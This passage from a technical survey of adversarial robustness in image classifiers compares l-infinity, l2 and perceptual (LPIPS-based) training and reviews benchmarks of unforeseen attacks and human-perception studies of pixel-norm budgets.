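They concluded that l2 training may be better than the more popular l-infinity training, and that robustness to one kind of change can reduce robustness to others.

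They also warned against testing a narrow range of attack sizes. By choosing mismatched ranges from their own results, they could make the l1 and elastic attacks look stronger than they were. They recommended starting with a size so small that a network trained on the attack does almost as well as on clean images. The largest size should substantially reduce accuracy even after such training, or distort the images enough to confuse people. The multi-norm results above mostly use a single size for each norm, so the exact gap between, say, l1 and l2 carry-over depends on the sizes chosen. Tramèr and Boneh's MNIST finding is less open to this objection, because the l-infinity network did no better than an undefended one against l1 attacks of a size at which l1 training gave 78.5% accuracy.

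### A benchmark of unforeseen attacks

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark for attacks that a network's designers haven't prepared for. It uses l1, elastic and JPEG attacks, plus three new ones that overlay fog, snow or striped patterns called Gabor noise. An attacker optimises each distortion, for example by choosing the brightness of each snowflake.

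The score for each attack is a network's total accuracy across six attack sizes, divided by the best total that training on that attack could achieve, and multiplied by 100. A score of 100 means the network does as well as if its designers had known the attack in advance. The "unforeseen" score in the table is the average of the scores for the six attacks. An ordinary network scores 14.0, with a clean accuracy of 86.7%.

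| l-infinity training budget | Clean | l-infinity score | Unforeseen score | l2 training budget | Clean | l-infinity score | Unforeseen score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 | 0.6 | 86.6% | 38.0 | 27.1 |
| 2/255 | 85.5% | 59.8 | 36.9 | 1.2 | 85.9% | 49.7 | 33.3 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 | 2.4 | 84.7% | 61.9 | 40.0 |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 | 4.7 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 46.8 |
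| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 | 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 | 18.8 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 50.5 |

At small budgets, l-infinity and l2 training are about equally good. The l-infinity network trained at 4/255 has a clean accuracy of 83.9% and an unforeseen score of 42.3. Interpolating between the two nearest l2 networks gives the same score at the same clean accuracy. Beyond 8/255, l-infinity training keeps improving robustness to its own attack for a while but loses robustness to others, while l2 training continues to help with both. Kang and colleagues suggest that networks trained on large l-infinity budgets fit l-infinity distortions too closely.

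The correlation between the l-infinity and unforeseen scores, calculated from the table, is above 0.99 for the six l2-trained networks but only 0.34 for the six l-infinity-trained ones. These are small samples, and each covers a deliberately wide range of budgets. Still, the l-infinity score seems to be a good indicator of general robustness only for networks that weren't trained against l-infinity attacks, and most networks on the RobustBench leaderboard were trained against them.

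### Is l-infinity training better than no robust training?

In a 2023 revision of the benchmark paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues replaced the l1 and fog attacks in the main set with four new ones and reported plain accuracy at one medium size for each attack. The table shows three versions of ResNet-50 on the full ImageNet.

| Attack | What it changes | Ordinary | l-infinity, 8/255 | l2, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
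| JPEG | Frequency components | 0.0% | 6.9% | 39.7% |
| Elastic | Positions, by warping | 4.4% | 11.8% | 11.9% |
| Wood | Overlays a wood-grain pattern | 6.3% | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| Glitch | Shifts colours in horizontal bars | 0.4% | 14.4% | 12.2% |
| Kaleidoscope | Overlays coloured polygons | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Pixel | Merges pixels into blocks | 0.3% | 5.2% | 9.7% |
| Snow | Adds snowflakes | 0.1% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
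| Gabor | Overlays striped noise | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Average | | 1.6% | 10.0% | 13.9% |

L-infinity training improved accuracy against all eight attacks. It also raised the average accuracy of a more modern network, ConvNeXt, from 9.7% to 22.3% at the same model size. There is therefore strong evidence that l-infinity training beats ordinary training against optimised attacks on photographs, although the gain against rotations, Gabor noise and polygons is tiny.

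L-infinity robustness does not carry over to distortions that nobody has optimised to fool the network. With random settings for the same eight attacks, the ordinary ResNet-50 scored 55.2% and the l-infinity-trained one 40.6%. The robust network starts from a much lower clean accuracy (54.5%, compared with 76.1%), and random snow or stripes seldom exploit the weaknesses that robust training removes. Someone who expects bad weather but no attacker would do better with the ordinary network.

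### Is it better than other training at the same cost?

L2 training is the fairest comparison for l-infinity training because the two take about the same amount of computation. When both ResNet-50s have a clean accuracy of roughly 63%, the l2-trained one averages 12.2% accuracy against the eight attacks and the l-infinity-trained one averages 7.9%. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore recommend l2 training as the stronger baseline.

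But at the largest budgets, shown in the table, l2 training's advantage comes entirely from the JPEG attack. Without it, the averages are 10.4% for l-infinity and 10.2% for l2. The frequency transform behind JPEG is close to a rotation, which preserves l2 length but not l-infinity size, and this probably explains why l2 training helps so much against that attack. On CIFAR-10, with a very large set of generated training images, the two were also about even, at 51.5% for l-infinity and 51.2% for l2. So l2 training is at least as good on average in these tests, but the size of its advantage depends on which attacks the benchmark includes.

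Some additions to l-infinity training help more than changing the norm. Adding PixMix, which blends training images with other pictures, raised the average on the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark from 41.4% to 47.4%, and clean accuracy from 84.3% to 87.1%. Meta Noise Generation, which trains against several norms, scored 51.1%, compared with 39.8% for plain l-infinity training in the same comparison.

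Training on more types of attack doesn't always improve robustness enough to justify the extra computation. On ImageNet-100, Kang and colleagues trained on l-infinity and l2 attacks together. This took twice as much computation as l2 training alone, but raised the best score against unforeseen attacks only from 50.7 to 50.9. Adding l-infinity attacks to l1 training made the network less robust to l1 attacks than l1 training alone at the same size.

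### Is it enough?

The best l-infinity-trained network that Kaufmann and colleagues highlight, a vision transformer, averages 25.8% accuracy against the eight attacks. People did much better in a multiple-choice test on 200 classes, where majority votes of four raters were right for 91.2% of the attacked images and 95.4% of the clean ones. The network's task is different because it has to choose among 1,000 classes, but the attacks plainly leave most pictures recognisable. Only the glitch attack gave people much trouble, with 80.2% correct.

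Some models reach such scores without adversarial training. A large ConvNeXt-V2 network averages 19.2%, and DINOv2, a transformer pretrained on a very large collection of unlabelled images, averages 27.7%, the highest of all. Both have clean accuracies above 86%, about ten points higher than that of the l-infinity-trained transformer.

DINOv2's score may overstate its robustness, though. It kept 15.3% accuracy under l-infinity PGD at 4/255, but two of the stronger attacks in AutoAttack reduced this to zero. The same attacks lowered the l-infinity-trained ResNet-50's accuracy only from 38.9% to 33.8%. The eight unforeseen attacks also use PGD to optimise their distortions, so a stronger search might lower DINOv2's 27.7% much more than it would lower the l-infinity-trained transformer's 25.8%.

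## How well does the l-infinity norm track what people see?

Many researchers have treated pixel norms as a model of human vision, though Goodfellow didn't intend the l-infinity norm as one. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used a pixel norm in their attacks. In about a fifth of those 27, the researchers assumed without evidence that the norm matched human perception, and in half, they used it because other papers did.

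If a norm matches perception, images that look alike should be close together in that norm, and images that are close together should look alike. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, call these conditions necessity and sufficiency. If similar-looking images can be far apart, training a network against perturbations that are small in the norm misses some attacks that nobody would notice. If close images can look different, the same training teaches the network to ignore changes that people can see.

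### Images that look alike but are far apart

Small shifts and rotations violate the first condition. Sharif and colleagues use two examples from Engstrom and colleagues, who slightly rotated and shifted 32-by-32-pixel pictures. A network then labelled a dog as a cat and a horse as a truck. The altered pictures still resemble the originals, but their l-infinity distance from them is at least 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 28 times the usual budget of 8/255. The l2 distance is at least 15.83, compared with a usual budget of 0.5, and at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values differ.

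Moving an edge turns some bright pixels dark and some dark pixels bright, as in the six-pixel row that Wong and colleagues shifted. Raising the l-infinity budget to 0.87 doesn't help, because it would also let an attacker erase the picture completely.

Tramèr and Boneh found that l-infinity training also gives little protection against such changes in practice, although some of their rotations were easy to see.

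### Small changes that people misread

The second condition is harder to test because it depends on the budget. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) argues that a change with a small norm can greatly alter what people see, for example by removing an important edge or changing a single pixel. But a single-pixel change is guaranteed to be small only in the l0 norm, and its l-infinity norm can be as large as possible.

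Sharif and colleagues ran three online studies, one for each of three norms, with 399 participants in total. Each participant saw 25 small pictures and chose one of ten labels for each. One group saw unaltered pictures. Another saw adversarial examples meant to fool a network but not people, and a third saw pictures meant to fool both. The networks were the adversarially trained ones that Mądry and colleagues had published. The table gives the average share of pictures that people labelled correctly.

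| Pictures | Size of change | Unaltered | Meant to fool the network only | Meant to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | l0, under 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The most striking figure is 3%, for l0. A member of the team edited those digits by hand in a photo editor, much as you might turn a 3 into an 8 with a pen. People's confidence in their answers averaged 4.19 on a five-point scale, so they evidently saw a different digit.

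For l-infinity, the researchers used PGD and adjusted the picture after every step, raising its structural similarity (SSIM) to the original for one group and lowering it for the other. SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure. Average confidence fell from 4.45 on the unaltered pictures to 3.04 on those with lowered similarity. People had to pick one of the ten labels, so many of the wrong answers may have been guesses about pictures they couldn't make out.

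The l-infinity limit of 0.1 is about 25/255, three times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, and the l2 limit of 6 is twelve times the usual one. The study shows that people can misread pictures within a large l-infinity budget, but it doesn't test 8/255. Sharif and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to fool people at lower limits, but add that lower limits might also stop attacks on networks from succeeding. At 8/255, however, attacks still succeed on some images against even the leading CIFAR-10 networks.

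The results also don't show that l2 is the safer norm, although people did better in the l2 study. A change of at most 0.1 in l-infinity norm to a CIFAR-10 image is at most 5.54 in l2 norm, so the pictures that people got right only 36% of the time also lie within an l2 budget of 6. The l2 attack didn't find pictures as misleading as those.

### When a change becomes visible

People can often see that a picture has changed even when the change is far too weak to make them misread it. Sen and colleagues measured how strong a change must be for people to notice it. Participants viewed photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 by 299 pixels. They used the arrow keys to strengthen a change one step at a time until they could just notice it, and they could also step back to the original. Of the 68 participants, 42 passed the attention checks.

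Most of the changes moved the chosen colour values towards mid-grey by the same amount, so the threshold is also the l-infinity size of the change. If the l-infinity norm tracked visibility, all the thresholds for one photograph would be the same.

| Photograph | What changed | Values changed | Median threshold (steps out of 255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Rectangle of 8 by 12 pixels | 288 | 35 |
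| Cat | Square of 101 by 101 pixels | 30,603 | 12 |
| Cat | Red values at random places | 288 | 62 |
| Cat | Red values around the eyes | 288 | 37 |
| Panda | Red values at random places | 288 | 57.5 |
| Panda | All three colours of random pixels | 288 | 31 |
| Panda | Square of 101 by 101 pixels | 30,603 | 6 |
| Panda | Whole photograph | 268,203 | 9.5 |

For the cat, the thresholds range from 12 to 62 steps. People noticed much smaller changes to a large square than to a small rectangle, which supports Tanay and Griffin's objection to the norm. Many participants never noticed when a single red value changed by 128 steps, half the full range.

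Counting the changed pixels doesn't solve the problem. The two changes to the cat's red values affect the same number of values, so at equal strength they have the same size in every p-norm. Yet people noticed the one around the eyes at 37 steps and the scattered one only at 62, a difference that no choice of p can explain. In the panda photograph, people even noticed the change to the large square at a lower strength than the same change to the whole image. Sen and colleagues suspect that the square's border stood out against the black-and-white animal.

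They also tested noise from the fast gradient sign method, which changes every value by about the same amount. At the median threshold for the panda, the total change was 1,068,581 steps over 268,203 values, or about 4 steps per value. This noise was therefore just visible at the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255, while participants needed 9.5 steps to notice the whole photograph fading. The test was sensitive because participants could watch the noise appear. Someone who saw only the altered photograph might well miss it.

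Of the measures compared, the p-norm with p = 3 came closest to giving equal thresholds, though the thresholds still varied a lot. SSIM, distances between a network's internal features, and the earth mover's distance did worse. The version of the earth mover's distance tested compares histograms along a single axis, so its result is weak evidence about the Wasserstein distance for intensity that moves around a picture.

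### When a robust network should change its answer

Adversarial training assumes that every change within the budget leaves the true label alone. When this is false, a network can fail by keeping its answer. Jacobsen and colleagues introduced such failures in 2019 as invariance-based adversarial examples, and Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied them within norm budgets. If f(x) is the network's label for a correctly classified image x and O(x) is the label people give it, an altered image x* is such an example when

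$$f(x^*) = f(x), \qquad O(x^*) \ne O(x), \qquad \|x^* - x\| \le \varepsilon ,$$

and people still recognise x* as a member of some class.

To find these images automatically, the researchers compared each of 100 MNIST test digits with digits from other classes, which they could rotate or shift slightly. They used the closest match to guide the change. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and ordinary digits. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the answers gave the same new label.

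| How they altered the digit | l-infinity, 0.3 | l-infinity, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Automatically | 21% | 37% |
| By hand | 26% | 88% |

Goodfellow found that the closest digits with different labels were 0.76 apart in l-infinity distance, which made a budget of 0.3 look safe. But he compared only digits in the dataset, and people also recognise digits outside it. With a budget of 0.4, an attacker can dim a white stroke to 0.6 and draw a new one at 0.4, nearly as bright as the first.

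On digits where perturbations of up to 0.3 had changed people's answers, an undefended network agreed with the new human label 33% of the time, while the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained at that budget never did. These percentages come from small numbers of images, but at 0.4 the undefended network also agreed with people more often than any of the robust networks did.

A network with certified robustness can still fail this way. Tramèr and colleagues tested one with a certified accuracy of 87% at an l-infinity distance of 0.4. On their 100 automatically altered digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the 50 digits altered by hand, agreement fell to 12%, about what guessing would give. These results don't contradict the proof, which covers only whether the network's label stays the same, not whether people would still give the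 image that label.

### The trade-off between the two failures

Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that gives an image a different true label. If a network's training budget is below ε*, the network may still misclassify images that have changed by more than the budget but look the same to people, such as the rotated dog. If the budget is above ε*, a network that is robust throughout the budget must give the original label to some images whose true class has changed. Only a distance that places all images of one class closer to each other than to any image of another class would avoid both problems.

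Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect perceptual distance is as hard as solving the classification task. Given such a distance and one labelled example of each class, a program could correctly label any new picture by finding the nearest example. The proof doesn't rule out imperfect distances that work better than l-infinity.

In their experiments, the conflict began well below ε*. On the altered digits, networks trained at l-infinity budgets under 0.1 already agreed with people less often than an undefended network did, and agreement fell further as the budget grew. The effect also extended beyond the training budget. A network trained at 0.2 too often kept its original answer on digits altered by 0.3 or more, even though training at 0.3 gives very little robustness at 0.4.

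Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal this problem. MNIST digits are centred, upright and nearly black and white, so crude features can predict the label. For example, the number of pixels above half brightness is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, and l-infinity changes of 0.4 barely affect it. A network can rely on this feature and appear very robust, even though it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits made networks agree with people more often, but at large perturbation budgets they still did worse than an undefended network.

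There is less evidence for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite an l-infinity change of 16/255 that made a picture of a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, and shower curtains are also an ImageNet class. They also cite changes of 32/255 that could gradually turn CIFAR-10 images from one class into another, which is well below the distances that Huster and colleagues measured between most CIFAR-10 images of different classes. As with the digits, the distances between classes in a dataset seem to overstate how much an attacker can change an image before its true label is in doubt.

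The usual budgets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are smaller than the changes in all of these examples. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only vision task on which networks had become robust at large budgets, and they expected the conflict to appear elsewhere once robustness improved. In another of their examples, an l2 change of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same l2 size is invisible. The l-infinity norm avoids this problem, because a budget of 8/255 permits faint noise but not the replacement of one object with another.

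### How much distortion a budget allows

Software can measure distortion on far more images than people can label. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) used PGD to alter 24,000 generated and real images at three l-infinity budgets, for a dataset that tests detectors of AI-generated pictures. They then measured SSIM and also LPIPS, which is a distance based on a network's internal features. Identical images have an SSIM of 1 and an LPIPS of 0.

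| l-infinity budget | Average LPIPS | Average SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| 16/255 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| 32/255 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

Eddoubi and colleagues avoid calling any of these changes imperceptible, because neither score tests what people can see. They say the two larger budgets cause clearly measurable changes to the images' structure. Even at 8/255, the standard deviation of LPIPS is 0.07, nearly as large as the average, so the same budget distorts some images much more than others.

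SSIM itself can be a poor guide to what people see. Sharif and colleagues found an SSIM of only 0.36 between the original horse image and the slightly rotated one. Swapping the faces of two actors in a portrait gave 0.95, higher than the 0.87 from adding random noise to the same portrait.

An l-infinity budget also limits only the most that any pixel can change. *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2021) compared attacks with the same l-infinity limit of 16 steps in pixel value. Images from PGD had a root-mean-square change of about 7 steps, because many pixels moved much less than the limit allowed. Two variants that build up momentum from one iteration to the next reached about 12. The fast gradient sign method comes close to the maximum of 16.

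The attacks with larger l2 sizes were generally better at fooling networks other than the one they were designed against. When Chen and colleagues held the root-mean-square change at 15 steps, almost all the methods did about equally well. An attack can therefore appear to transfer better at the same l-infinity budget simply because it changes the picture more. The researchers show examples in which the larger changes are easier to see, but they didn't run a user study.

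### Limiting the largest change

L1 attacks have the opposite problem, because they can concentrate the whole budget in a few values. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, limited the change to each value and kept the l1 budget the same. On ImageNet photographs, with an l1 budget of 20 and an ordinary ResNet-50, three attacks gave these results.

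| Attack | Limit per value | Success without the limit | Success with it | Fall in median LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD | 4/255 | 89.4% | 85.5% | 68% |
| SLIDE | 8/255 | 86.6% | 83.7% | 26% |
| FMN | 8/255 | 90.1% | 88.6% | 38% |

For APGD, limiting the largest change removed about two-thirds of the measured distortion and lowered the attack's success rate by only four percentage points. This supports the l-infinity norm's central idea, that large local changes are easy to see and often unnecessary for an attack. But to stay this successful, the attack has to search within the limit from the start. On CIFAR-10, APGD succeeded 92% of the time when the search was limited to 16/255, but only 47% of the time when the perturbation was cut down to that limit after the search.

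The 68% fall is from a median LPIPS of 0.0155 to 0.0049, and both are far below the average of 0.09 at 8/255 in RAID. The l1 budget explains much of why these distances are so small. With a total of 20 and at most 4/255 per value, an attacker can change only about 1,275 of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 image (less than 1%) by the full amount. An ordinary l-infinity attack could change all of them by that much. These results therefore support limiting both the total change and the largest change, rather than using l-infinity alone.

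These results also don't fully extend to robust networks. When Shirian and colleagues attacked networks trained for l-infinity robustness on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, APGD could keep 95% of its success only by making large, concentrated changes. These networks already resist faint changes, so limiting how much each value could change removed the changes that worked best against them.

Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, tested norms from ℓ1 to ℓ2, including values of p between the two, on nine network designs and four image datasets. They adjusted each attack until it cut a network's accuracy to a third of its normal level, then measured how sparse and how smooth the perturbations were. Values of p between 1.3 and 1.5 gave the best balance of sparsity and smoothness.

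Their experiments didn't include l-infinity or ask people what they could see. Sparse and smooth changes may be harder to notice, but Sen and colleagues found the best match to human thresholds at p = 3, well outside this range. The two results are compatible because Sen and colleagues measured how people respond to a given change, while the earlier experiments described the shape of successful attacks.

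### Do attackers need to hide?

How well the l-infinity norm tracks what people see matters for security only if attackers need their changes to go unnoticed. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to keep the altered input indistinguishable from the original, but they found no convincing case.

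Attackers differ in what they have to preserve. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally needs to get past a copyright detector, but the viewers want the stream to get through and will put up with odd cropping or a large border. A spammer has to deliver an advertisement but can design the picture from scratch. A person on a banned list who wants to fool a face-recognition camera may have to avoid looking suspicious to the guards, but the guards have no original face for comparison. In each case, the attacker either has no original image to stay close to or doesn't need to stay within a small distance of it.

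The stop sign is a popular example in research on small adversarial changes. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss the sign could compute a subtle pattern, print it and hope it works in different light and from different angles. Knocking the sign over or covering it with a bag is easier and more reliable. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a safe car has to cope with missing ones anyway.

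Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that being hard to notice can help an attacker, for instance by delaying discovery or making the attack easier to deny, but they argue that an attacker who can't succeed with an invisible change can usually try a visible one. This applies well to attacks on the detectors of generated images in RAID. Someone spreading a fake news photograph wants it to look good, so faint noise is an attractive way past a detector, but the noise doesn't have to be invisible. At 8/255, noise designed without access to DDA, a recent detector, reduced it to near chance. DDA ranked a generated image above a real one 93% of the time before the attack and 52% afterwards.

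One reply to this criticism is that small-norm robustness is a minimum requirement. An attacker who can edit an image freely can also add faint noise, so a network that fails within 8/255 will fail against that attacker too. This argument holds when attackers can control the pixel values directly and every change within the budget preserves the true label. But meeting the minimum requirement may not improve security much if an attacker can easily switch to a rotation or a sticker instead.

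Another reply is that the l-infinity problem is a research model, useful because it is precise and still unsolved. This is close to Goodfellow's view of it as a toy game, and Gilmer and colleagues don't dispute it. They criticise papers that claim to improve security, not those that study robustness to understand how networks generalise or to mimic biological vision. Even in this simple setting, robustness has been hard to measure reliably. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that turned out to be less robust than first reported.

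The distinction matters because robust networks are usually less accurate on unaltered images. A researcher studying how networks work can accept that loss, but the maker of a self-driving car may not. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that a classifier is worth having if it resists faint noise but recognizes ordinary stop signs less accurately.

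## Would a learned perceptual distance be a better measure?

People notice edges, textures and shapes more than single pixel values, so a distance that depends on these features might measure small changes better than a pixel norm does. The two best-known candidates are SSIM and LPIPS.

### From SSIM to LPIPS

SSIM compares two patches x and y by their mean brightness μ, their standard deviation σ and their covariance σ_xy:

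$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1}\;\cdot\;\frac{2\sigma_{xy}+C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2} .$$

The small constants C₁ and C₂ prevent division by zero. The first factor compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and structure. Software usually computes the score in many small regions and averages the results.

SSIM changes little when the whole patch brightens slightly, and the second factor stays at 1. It is much more sensitive to movement. If a patch of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, moves sideways by one pixel, every pixel switches between black and white. The covariance becomes −σ² and the second factor drops to about −1, its lowest possible value, although the two patches look almost the same.

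Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, introduced LPIPS, which compares images through a network that has already learned to classify photographs. The calculation has four steps:

1. Pass both images through the network and record the outputs of several layers. Each position in a layer has a list of numbers, one per feature.
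2. Scale every list to length 1, so that only the mixture of features matters and not their overall strength.
3. Subtract one image's list from the other's, multiply each difference by a weight for that feature, and add up the squares.
4. Average the result over all positions in a layer, then add up the layers.

In symbols, with ŷ and ŷ′ for the two images' scaled features, w for the weights, and N for the number of positions p in a layer l,

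$$\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,x') = \sum_l \frac{1}{N_l}\sum_{p}\big\|\,w_l \odot (\hat y_{l,p} - \hat y'_{l,p})\big\|_2^2 .$$

The weights are fitted to human judgements. Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 judgements, mostly by showing people a small patch with two distorted versions and asking which version was closer to the original. Training adjusts the weights until the distances from the original to the two versions predict people's choices. For VGG, one of the three networks they used, this means fitting only 1,472 weights while the rest of the network stays fixed. Retraining the whole network worked better on the distortions used in training but worse on the output of real image-processing software.

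A measure's score for each choice is the share of people who agree with it. The l2 distance scored 63.2% and SSIM 63.1%, while the three networks scored between 67.0% and 68.9% even without fitted weights. People agreed with one another 73.9% of the time, but a measure that always picked the majority's choice would score higher than that. If four out of five people prefer one patch, the majority choice scores 80%, while a person's choice scores 68% on average.

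### Attacks and training with an LPIPS budget

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used LPIPS to define a threat model. They left out the fitted weights and took the ordinary l2 distance between the two images' scaled features, φ(x) and φ(x′). The attacker may change the pixels in any way that satisfies

$$\|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\|_2 \le \varepsilon .$$

Finding the best step is harder than under l-infinity, where it is just the sign of the gradient. If the matrix J describes how the features respond to small changes in each pixel, the best step is proportional to

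$$(J^\top J)^{-1}\,\nabla_x \text{loss} .$$

The inverse makes the step larger in directions that the features hardly register and smaller in directions that affect them strongly. The first of their two attacks, perceptual PGD, approximates this step repeatedly and brings the image back within the budget each time. The stronger one, the Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA), searches for the image that maximises

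$$\text{loss}(x') - \lambda\,\max\big(0,\; \|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|_2 - \varepsilon\big),$$

so it pays a penalty only for leaving the budget. It starts with a small λ, increases it tenfold whenever the image ends up outside the budget, and finishes with a projection if necessary.

Perceptual adversarial training, or PAT, trains a network on images generated by a faster version of LPA. The features used to compute the distance can come from a separate network, AlexNet, or from the network being trained, in which case the distance changes during training.

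To check whether LPIPS matches what people see, Laidlaw and colleagues showed participants a photograph and an altered copy for one second each and asked whether the two were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers on seven attacks, each at three sizes. An attack's average LPIPS distance, computed with AlexNet, had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of people who noticed the change. That share was 7%, 11% and 39% for l-infinity budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. When the two pictures were identical, participants called them different 4.1% of the time.

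The correlation is between averages for whole attacks, so it is weaker evidence about single images. Even whole attacks with the same LPIPS budget can differ considerably in how visible their changes are. At a budget of 0.5, people noticed 9% of the changes from perceptual PGD and 27% of those from LPA, perhaps because LPA uses more of the budget.

### Does perceptual training beat l-infinity training?

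The main comparison uses 100 ImageNet classes and five attacks, none of which PAT trains on. The attack budgets include 4/255 for l-infinity and about 4.7 for l2. An ordinary network labels 89.1% of clean images correctly, but its accuracy falls to 2.4% under the recolouring attack and to zero under every other attack. The table gives the robust networks' accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Clean | l-infinity | l2 | JPEG | Warping | Recolouring | All five | LPA |
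|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| l2 | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 | 0.5 |
| PAT, own features | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 | 2.4 |
| PAT, AlexNet features | 75.7 | 46.8 | 41.0 | 55.9 | 39.0 | 40.8 | 25.5 | 1.6 |

PAT with the network's own features gives 32.5% accuracy against all five attacks, compared with 0.5% for l-infinity training, but it loses about nine points of clean accuracy and eleven points against l-infinity attacks. PAT with AlexNet features has nearly the same clean accuracy as the l2 network, but it doubles the accuracy against all five attacks, from 12.3% to 25.5%, and does at least as well on four of the five separately.

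Laidlaw and colleagues attribute the gain to how LPIPS measures different attacks. It assigns similar distances to noise, warping and recolouring that people notice about equally often, so a moderate budget can cover them together. A pixel budget would have to be enormous to do the same, because pixel norms assign these changes very different distances.

The results on CIFAR-10 are less clear-cut. TRADES, in the second row of the next table, is a variant of l-infinity adversarial training. The "max" network was trained on the worst of the four attacks for each image. An ordinary network has a clean accuracy of 94.8%.

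| Training | Clean | l-infinity, 8/255 | l2, 1 | Warping | Recolouring | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 |
| l-infinity (TRADES) | 84.9 | 52.5 | 23.3 | 9.2 | 60.6 | 4.6 |
| l2 | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 4.0 |
| All four attacks ("max") | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 21.4 |
| PAT, own features, budget 0.4 | 84.1 | 31.1 | 36.3 | 10.3 | 67.4 | 4.9 |
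| PAT, own features, budget 0.5 | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 21.9 |
| PAT, AlexNet features, budget 1 | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 |

With a budget of 0.4, PAT is about as accurate as TRADES on clean images and against all four attacks together, but 21 points less accurate against l-infinity attacks. Raising the budget to 0.5 lowers clean accuracy by less than two points and more than quadruples accuracy against warping. Much of PAT's advantage on CIFAR-10 therefore depends on choosing a budget large enough to cover the warping attack. The network with the highest accuracy against all four attacks together, 27.8%, is 23 points less accurate on clean images than an ordinary network. PAT with its own features roughly matches the "max" network without training on any of the four attacks, and it trains in a quarter of the time.

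PAT also leaves networks vulnerable to perceptual attacks: LPA reduces the accuracy of every network in the study, including those trained with PAT, to at most 2.4% on the ImageNet classes and 9.8% on CIFAR-10. Attacks within the perceptual budget are evidently much harder to defend against than those within the usual pixel budgets, though people also notice LPA's changes more often than those of a 4/255 l-infinity attack.

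### Mixing noise with small movements

An attacker limited by perception can combine different kinds of change. Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples*, paired l-infinity noise with "flow", which lets each pixel take its value from a point slightly to one side. Flow has little effect in a flat area, where neighbouring pixels are alike, but a large effect at an edge. If noise can change a value by up to 8 steps and flow can reach up to 0.4 pixels horizontally and vertically, their theorem implies that noise can change a pixel more than flow can when the pixel differs from all its neighbours by less than 10 steps. Flow can change it more when it differs by more than 20 steps from a pixel directly beside, above or below it. In a picture with both kinds of area, combining the two methods can therefore produce altered versions that neither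 could produce alone.

The test used a CIFAR-10 network trained against both methods together. The table shows LPIPS multiplied by 1,000 and one minus SSIM multiplied by 100. For both, lower values mean less measured distortion.

| Noise limit (steps) | Flow limit (pixels) | Accuracy | LPIPS | 1 − SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 36.1% | 2.83 | 1.79 |
| 0 | 1.6 | 24.3% | 5.00 | 3.63 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 22.8% | 2.63 | 1.56 |
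| 8 | 1.6 | 9.7% | 4.13 | 2.75 |

Adding a little flow to the noise fooled the network more often and lowered both distortion scores. So an l-infinity budget excludes some attacks that are stronger and, by these measures, less visible.

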